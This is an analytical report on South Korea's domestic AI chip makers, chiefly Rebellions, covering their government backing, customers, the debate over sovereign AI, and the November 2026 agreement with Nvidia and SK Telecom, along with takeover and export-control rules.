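- DeepX proposed export vouchers. An early trial with a foreign customer can cost several hundred million won, while a resulting contract may be worth several billion. Large foreign companies also demand quality guarantees lasting three to ten years.
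- HyperAccel's chief executive, Kim Joo-young, asked for shared testing facilities. Kim pointed out that making a prototype is very different from reliably supplying 10,000 units a month, which requires automated equipment to find faulty chips quickly.

Kim's proposal could be a compromise between one champion and five separate companies. The state could pay once for expensive equipment that all five share, and still let them compete on design.

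The government has delivered most on capital and moved more slowly on performance testing. In December 2025 the industry launched K-Perf, a shared performance measure for Korean NPUs, through a council that includes Rebellions, FuriosaAI and potential buyers such as Naver Cloud, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Public Release of Domestic NPU Performance Indicator*. In June 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised to improve K-Perf and set up a technical support centre, and cited $30 million in export contracts, according to 윤 (2026) in *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 완성 위한 핵심 기반 마련"…'K-AI 반도체' 확산 주력*. In July his ministry agreed with the American chipmaker AMD to test Korean NPUs in the same systems as AMD's processors. It also supported Rebellions' November agreement with Nvidia, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia, Rebellions, SK Telecom to advance sovereign AI infrastructure* (2026).

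Public purchasing has moved more slowly. In April 2025, a joint plan by South Korean ministries envisaged Korean chips making up to 50 percent of the National AI Computing Centre by 2030, so a far smaller share would also fit the plan. The centre is to have 15,000 AI chips, according to Digital Today's *National AI computing centre to get Public Growth Fund investment*. Half of that would be 7,500 chips, nearly twice FuriosaAI's first production batch. At the September forum, one government official was still suggesting a review of which GPU-based projects could use NPUs, and another spoke in general terms about better incentives.

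### Whether customers would choose the chips unprompted

Rebellions' published performance figures are encouraging but do not settle the question. The company reports 56.8 tokens per second for Rebel100 on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which is about 11 joules per token if the chip draws its full 600 watts. Serving many users at once should reduce that considerably. In July 2026 Rebellions ran an SK Telecom model with 500 billion weights on its servers, according to 이데일리's *리벨리온, 국산 NPU로 SKT 500B AI 모델 구동 성공* (2026). At one byte per weight, such a model needs the memory of at least four Rebel100s or eight ATOM-Max cards, so this was a real test of whether the chips can work together. To choose between suppliers, though, a buyer would need to see the same model running on a rival's server, with the price and measured power of both servers.

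Rebel100 is also late. Rebellions first promised REBEL for June 2025. In March 2026 it aimed to expand mass production by July, but at the end of July Wang reported that shipments would begin in the second half of the year. The newest chip therefore contributed little or nothing to sales before the autumn, and most of the evidence from customers concerns ATOM and ATOM-Max.

| Customer or partner | Investor in Rebellions? | Use | Latest reported stage |
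|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Yes | Call summaries and help with reading pet scans | In live services, April 2026 |
| SK Telecom | Yes | Spam filtering and a financial assistant | Tests, June 2025 |
| KT | Yes | ATOM-Max server sold with KT's language model | On sale, August 2026 |
| Ecopeace, in the United Arab Emirates | Not known | Analysing video from water-cleaning robots | In use, September 2026 |
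| Callosum, in the United Kingdom | Not known | More than 100 racks for a research cluster | Project under way, September 2026 |
| ai&, in Japan | Not known | RebelRack systems in a Tokyo data centre | First batch agreed, September 2026 |

SK Telecom provides the best evidence that Rebellions' chips are in regular use. Its call-summary service handles up to 50 million software requests a day, though the company does not specify how many of them run on the chips. SK Telecom was testing ATOM in four services in 2025, but in April 2026 it named only two of them, not including spam filtering, as using Rebellions' chips. The chips are evidently good enough for some live services, although SK Telecom is a shareholder and therefore not a neutral customer.

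KT, an early investor, began selling a server that combines ATOM-Max with its own language model on 19 August 2026. International Business Times' *Korea's First Sovereign AI Appliance Ships* (2026) presents it as a product for banks, government agencies and other organisations that must keep their internal networks separate from the internet. These organisations cannot send sensitive data to an online chatbot, but they can run a model on their own premises. KT's customers could meet the same need with a server that uses Nvidia GPUs, so their orders would be better evidence of demand than KT's decision to offer the product.

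The foreign projects are a more promising test of whether customers choose Rebellions' chips freely. Callosum and ai& are not among the main strategic investors that Digital Today listed in March, and ai&, a Japanese company, has no obvious reason to favour a Korean chip. 권 (2026) reports in *리벨리온, 日 ai&와 맞손…도쿄 데이터센터에 '리벨랙' 100대 이상 공급 추진* that ai& plans to expand from a first batch to more than 100 RebelRacks. With 32 accelerators in each, that would be at least 3,200 chips. ai& intends to use them alongside GPUs, so it can compare costs directly.

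However, most of this business is still planned. The British cluster has government support, and the robot project in the Emirates is probably part of a programme whose export contracts the Korean government helped to win. FuriosaAI has foreign plans of a similar size. It installed servers in Lisbon in July 2026 and intends to supply more than 7,000 cards to a Swedish data centre, starting with 1,800 in 2027. DeepX already has 77 commercial orders worth more than $13 million from about ten countries and regions. Korean chipmakers can evidently find foreign buyers without being the national champion, at least for smaller chips.

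The best evidence for Park's side is revenue. Rebellions had sales of 32 billion won in 2025, more than five times FuriosaAI's and about three-quarters of the combined total for Rebellions, FuriosaAI, DeepX and HyperAccel. Rebellions told Lee that its 2025 sales were ten times those of 2023, which implies about 3.2 billion won in 2023. Some of the increase may have come from Sapeon's business, and an unknown share of the 2025 revenue came from SK Telecom and other shareholders.

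These figures leave out costs, and sales of this size could hardly pay for developing a chip like Rebel100. FuriosaAI is still making losses, according to a researcher at KB Securities. Rebellions' annual losses are harder to establish. The 300 billion won that Rebellions received from the fund and Korea Development Bank is more than nine times its 2025 revenue, while the 400 billion won of public money for FuriosaAI is about 70 times that company's revenue. By that measure Rebellions was the safer investment, although FuriosaAI had only just begun mass-producing its main product.

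## How much of sovereign AI computing must be Korean

SK Telecom could own and run a data centre in South Korea that contains only Nvidia GPUs. Supporters of sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to run AI on models, data and infrastructure it controls, disagree about whether such a data centre would qualify.

They disagree partly because they fear different things. In a September newsletter for Fortune, Gordon (2026) wrote that Europeans mainly want to keep personal data at home, that the Middle East and much of Asia want a local industry, and that smaller economies fear a foreign supplier cutting them off. A data centre in Korea protects data but does nothing for Korean chip designers. It also gives only temporary protection against a cut-off, because the operator could keep using its installed GPUs but could not add to them or replace them.

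Companies choose definitions of sovereign AI that suit them. SK Telecom wants to sell "sovereign tokens", meaning output from AI models running in its Korean data centres, whatever chips are inside. *SKT, 엔비디아 GPU·리벨리온 NPU 결합* (안, 박 and 권, 2026) reports that the company's chief technology officer, Chung Suk-geun, said Korean AI services still rely heavily on servers abroad. Gordon says Rebellions represents "sovereign silicon", a much stricter term meaning AI chips that do not depend on Nvidia or any other American or Chinese company.

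### The case for Korean processors

Ha Jung-woo, of the presidential AI strategy committee, argues for sovereign AI on the grounds that foreign supply could be cut off. In August 2026 Ha warned that the United States could again restrict exports of leading AI models, as it did in June with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha had earlier argued that a country could not entrust critical infrastructure for diplomacy or defence to foreign firms (The Diplomat, 2025).

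These warnings are mostly about models. Ha applied similar thinking to hardware in September, proposing that data centres adopt Korean chips in return for state help. The science ministry also wants self-reliance to start with the chip. Its "K-AI semiconductor full package" supports Korean chips, models, cloud infrastructure and services together, according to KDI's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026).

The June restriction is good evidence that Washington will limit exports of leading AI technology. But losing access to new chips would hurt more slowly than losing access to models, because a company can lose a foreign model it uses over the internet in a day, while GPUs already installed last for years. South Korea would have some time to react, but probably not enough to start a chip industry from nothing. Rebellions took about three years from its founding to launch ATOM, and longer to reach volume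 production.

The best reason to support Korean processors now is insurance. The country keeps engineers who can design a usable chip, even if Nvidia's is better today. Keeping them requires customers as well as grants. Asia Business Daily's *For Korean-Style AI to Move Beyond the Nvidia-Centric Paradigm* blames weak domestic demand for making FuriosaAI a takeover target for Meta.

### The case for buying the best GPUs

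*Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the only full solution to dependence on American models is to train your own model and run it on your own GPUs. It counts GPUs as your own if you have bought them, and it calls Nvidia the largest supporter of sovereign AI.

Thorbecke (2025), in *Is Asia's sovereign AI push an exercise in futility?*, goes further and doubts that governments should rebuild the underlying technology at all. In the Taipei Times (2025) version of the column, Thorbecke recommends spending on tools for healthcare, finance and public services, which are more likely to pay for themselves. On this view, hospitals and ministries could have spent the few hundred billion won that goes into a domestic chip on using AI.

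The South Korean government is much stricter about where AI models come from than where chips come from. In its competition to build a national AI model, it disqualified Naver Cloud for using vision and audio components from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, Kan and colleagues report. For the same round, it rented American hardware for other contestants to train on, with computing power equal to about 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

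The state's purchases follow the same pattern. In June 2026 the science ministry secured 9,704 Nvidia GPUs through a programme worth more than 2 trillion won (김 2026, *정부, 엔비디아 GPU 9704장 확보…이달 구매 발주 진행*). Its budget proposal for 2027 includes another 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Vera Rubin class (서 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*). That is 82 percent of the roughly 4.7 trillion won proposed for advanced models. The rest is 800 billion won for training data and 25 billion won for recruiting and training researchers. The cabinet approved the proposal on 1 September, but the National Assembly will make the final decision.

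That is 385 million won per GPU, so the budget presumably also covers servers, networking and other costs. The budget is about 15 times that of the 250 billion won project for testing Korean NPUs that Park mentioned to Kim in July.

However, the ministry wants the Vera Rubin GPUs for developing a model that can compete with the world's best, which Rebellions' chips could not do because they are for inference. "AI for All", a programme to give the public free chatbots, is a better test of the state's preferences because it is inference work. 서 reports that the programme's 250 billion won budget includes enough to rent about 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs.

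*공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도* (한, 2026) describes a plan to use Korean NPUs elsewhere in government, running civil servants' AI tools on them and comparing their performance and cost with those of the existing GPUs. The government also intends to take back and reassign GPUs that users leave idle, according to *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분* (이, 2026). It plans to put 16,832 advanced GPUs into use in 2027, probably including some of those it bought in June.

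The objection to relying on GPUs is that the country pays for sovereignty but remains dependent. *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding* (Benaich, 2025) calls this the "sovereign AI paradox" and cites a $20 billion project in the United Arab Emirates that runs entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure. Buying GPUs protects a country from losing access to a model, which may be the more urgent danger, but it leaves the country just as dependent on Nvidia for the next generation of hardware.

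### Park's position and how it changed

On 9 November 2026, Park said that sovereign AI does not require every technology and component to be Korean. 안 and colleagues report that he thinks Korea should take part in the key stages of the value chain to keep its technological independence, and should stay in charge of its data and infrastructure, but can buy the rest abroad.

Park had earlier emphasized doing without Nvidia more. In a March 2025 interview with Asia Business Daily, Park pointed out that China had built its own supply chain after American sanctions and that Huawei was running AI services without Nvidia. A Rebellions representative told KoreaTechDesk that the company was becoming a "non-U.S. alternative to NVIDIA". At the company's press day in December 2025, Park predicted five years of building infrastructure "centered on alternatives to Nvidia", according to The Investor. The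 headline of Bizhankook's *AI Semiconductor Unicorn Rebellions* included the words "Nvidia is Our Competitor".

Park's view of foreign technology in general has probably changed little. Rebellions was already using open international software and had Arm as an investor, and none of these earlier statements calls for an all-Korean system. His position on Nvidia has changed. In December, the alternative to Nvidia was supposed to include new ways of connecting chips, and Rebellions was planning its own chiplet to do this. Eleven months later, the company intended to use Nvidia's connections. Park explained the new position at the event where the companies signed the deal, so his explanation was also a sales pitch.

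### From the August talks to the November agreement

In August 2026 Park met Jensen Huang at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, California. On 21 August Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia and Rebellions were in early talks about a technical partnership, an investment or possibly an acquisition. The talks might not produce a deal, according to Dina's *Nvidia is in talks with chip designer Rebellions* (2026). Two days after the Bloomberg report, a Rebellions official confirmed the meeting but said of its content, "We do not know", according to MoneyToday's *Jensen Huang Meets Rebellion's Park Sung-hyun* (2026).

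Nvidia could absorb what Rebellions had without acquiring the company. Dina notes that Nvidia had spent the previous year buying access to rivals' designs without buying the companies. It paid Groq $20 billion for a licence, after which Groq was worth $3.5 billion. In mid-September, 권 found no confirmed negotiations over a partnership or a takeover, and people in the industry expected technical cooperation.

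Nvidia, Rebellions and SK Telecom signed a memorandum of understanding in Seoul on 9 November. Nvidia's announcement is dated 8 November, probably because of the time difference with California. The companies announced no investment in Rebellions. At the same event, Nvidia did announce investments in four other Korean startups, including the model developer Upstage, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026).

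Under the agreement, Nvidia supplies the rack design and the technology that connects the chips. Rebellions supplies its R200 NPU, which it is still developing. SK Telecom, a large shareholder in Rebellions, runs the combined system in its data centre with Korean models such as its own A.X K2. Nvidia says SK Telecom plans to use the systems for public services, including AI for All.

A memorandum of understanding is usually a statement of intent, and SK Telecom, Rebellions and Nvidia have announced no stricter terms. Without such terms, SK Telecom does not have to buy any R200s, Rebellions does not have to finish the chip by a given date, and Nvidia does not have to keep the programme open to later chips. The companies have not published an order volume or a price. The agreement is evidence that Nvidia thinks the combination is worth trying, but it adds nothing yet to Rebellions' sales.

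### How R200 would share a rack with Nvidia's chips

NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between its own GPUs, and NVLink Fusion opens it to other companies' processors. The system would also use MGX, Nvidia's standard design for server racks, so Rebellions would not have to design a new rack or find suppliers for all its parts.

The chips still need a way to exchange data, and Nvidia offers its partners a small bridging chiplet that translates between NVLink and UCIe. Rebellions already uses UCIe inside Rebel100, so the chiplet would be a natural choice for R200, but the companies have not announced how they will connect the chips.

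They have not announced how they will divide the work either. One of 권's industry sources suggested giving large calculations to GPUs and some inference to NPUs. For a language model, the GPUs could process the user's prompt and the NPUs could then generate the answer. Nvidia similarly pairs its GPUs with Groq-based chips.

To hand over a request, the GPU has to send the NPU the prompt's key-value cache. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token at 16-bit precision, so a 10,000-token prompt produces 3.3 gigabytes. Sending that would take about 66 milliseconds over a 400-gigabit network connection, and less than 4 milliseconds over NVLink on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction.

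A user would hardly notice that difference. The fast link matters far more when several chips share one large model, because they must exchange intermediate results many times for every token.

### Three to four years, or a new dependence

Park chose to use Nvidia's technology to save time. He told the audience in Seoul that copying its interconnect, switches and rack systems would take three to four years and huge amounts of capital. Jesse Clayton, a product marketing manager at Nvidia, similarly said that the chip is only a small part of the work.

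Both were promoting the agreement, but the estimate is plausible. Rebel100 took Rebellions about a year longer than planned, and building an interconnect for a whole rack also involves switches, cables and software. A rival system that arrived in 2030 would also have to compete with whatever Nvidia was selling by then.

The obvious objection is that this arrangement moves the dependence on Nvidia from the processor to the rack. If Nvidia stopped supplying South Korea, SK Telecom could not build another combined rack, however many R200s Rebellions had in stock, so the arrangement would protect against a cut-off little better than buying GPUs. Rebellions may also have to reveal technical details to its main competitor. One of 권's sources thought the hard question in any such partnership was how much information each side should share.

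Rebellions can limit the risk by continuing to sell its own RebelRack and by making R200 work without NVLink. Nvidia's rack would then be one way to sell the chip. If Rebellions stops developing its own connections to save money, it will need Nvidia's permission to sell large systems.

### Which layers South Korea controls

Many of the other parts of a Rebellions system come from abroad or depend on foreign tools.

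| Layer | Who controls it | Could Rebellions replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| NPU design | Rebellions, using mainly American design software | The software only with great difficulty |
| General-purpose processor in the server | Arm, a British company with a Japanese majority owner | Yes, with one from Intel or AMD |
| Manufacturing | Samsung | Slowly, by redesigning the chip for another manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC |
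| HBM | SK hynix and Samsung | Only partly, since Micron of the United States is the one other large maker |
| Links between dies | Nobody, since UCIe is an open standard | No need |
| Links across an R200 rack | Nvidia | Yes, with Ethernet or an open standard, but probably with lower performance |
| Software | Rebellions' own compiler and open-source tools such as PyTorch | Largely, since Rebellions can keep and change its copy of open-source code |

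South Korea is strongest in manufacturing and memory, where there are few alternative suppliers. Even there, Samsung depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines needed for its most advanced chips. A completely Korean AI chip is therefore not yet possible, and "sovereign silicon" in Gordon's sense is a more accurate description of who sells the chip than of how it is made.

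South Korea's position in memory chips supports Park's idea that controlling key parts is enough. Hertz notes that Samsung and SK hynix make most of the world's HBM, and Nvidia cannot build its leading GPUs without it. Before cutting off South Korea's GPUs, the American government would have to consider what might happen to Nvidia's memory supply. But South Korea would have that bargaining power even without Rebellions, which adds a processor to fall back on.

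Two other agreements in 2026 spread the risk. In April, SK Telecom, Arm and Rebellions agreed to develop a server in which Arm's new AGI CPU moves data, schedules jobs and handles the network, while the NPU does the model's calculations. Arm and Rebellions had already demonstrated the pairing in March with an OpenAI model of 120 billion weights. SK Telecom is considering running its A.X K1 model on the server. Because the server needs no Nvidia hardware, it protects against losing Nvidia as a supplier better than the November agreement does.

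The science ministry's July memorandum with AMD covers AMD's GPUs as well as its general-purpose processors. According to 권, the main task is to check that chips and software from different companies work together in real services. If the tests succeed, Korean chipmakers will have a second large partner and a better negotiating position with Nvidia. But AMD, like Nvidia, is American, so the agreement offers little protection against a US government decision.

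### Approval for a foreign takeover

South Korea has two laws that could give the government a veto if Nvidia, or any other foreign company, tried to buy Rebellions. One protects "national core technologies" and the other "national advanced strategic technologies". 권 reports that the industry ministry's approval could become an issue if Rebellions' technology falls into either category, but does not say whether it does.

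The owner of a strategic technology needs the ministry's approval before a foreign takeover. The owner of a core technology needs approval only if it developed the technology with state research money. Otherwise it has to notify the ministry, which can still stop the deal on national security grounds. The National Growth Fund's share purchase is an investment, so it would not obviously count as research money.

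These rules apply when a foreign buyer takes at least half of the shares, or becomes the largest shareholder and gains control of management. A small Nvidia stake would probably fall outside them, but a deal like the one with Groq might be covered because both laws also apply to transfers of protected technology to foreign companies. The Korea Fair Trade Commission could separately examine whether an acquisition would harm competition.

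The government would have influence even if neither technology law applied. Selling Rebellions to Nvidia would embarrass the government, which backed the company through the K-Nvidia project. SK and Park's managers could also refuse to sell.

### American export controls and customers abroad

LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Nvidia se rapproche de Rebellions, l’étoile montante coréenne* (2026) attributes Rebellions' success abroad to its freedom from American quotas, which it would lose if Nvidia bought it. This is partly right, but American law can still apply to a Korean company's chips. Rules the US Commerce Department issued in October 2023 also cover powerful chips that foreign companies make with American technology, and Samsung's factories depend on American equipment.

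Under those rules, a chip's score is its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that score 4,800 or more are controlled. Rebel100 scores 1,024 times 16, or 16,384, slightly more than Nvidia's H100. ATOM scores only 1,024, which may help explain why Rebellions could supply its older products to Saudi Arabia. Under the 2023 terms, the company would need an American licence to send Rebel100 there or to the United Arab Emirates. The United States has revised its controls repeatedly since then, so the current requirements may differ.

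Rebellions can still appeal to a government that worries about American suppliers, because an order from Washington to Nvidia would not automatically bind a Korean company, and a buyer with two suppliers is harder to pressure. The combined rack would weaken that appeal, because it contains Nvidia hardware whose export Washington can control directly. To serve customers who want a "non-U.S. alternative", Rebellions will have to keep offering large systems without Nvidia's parts and pay for at least some of the engineering that Park hoped to avoid.
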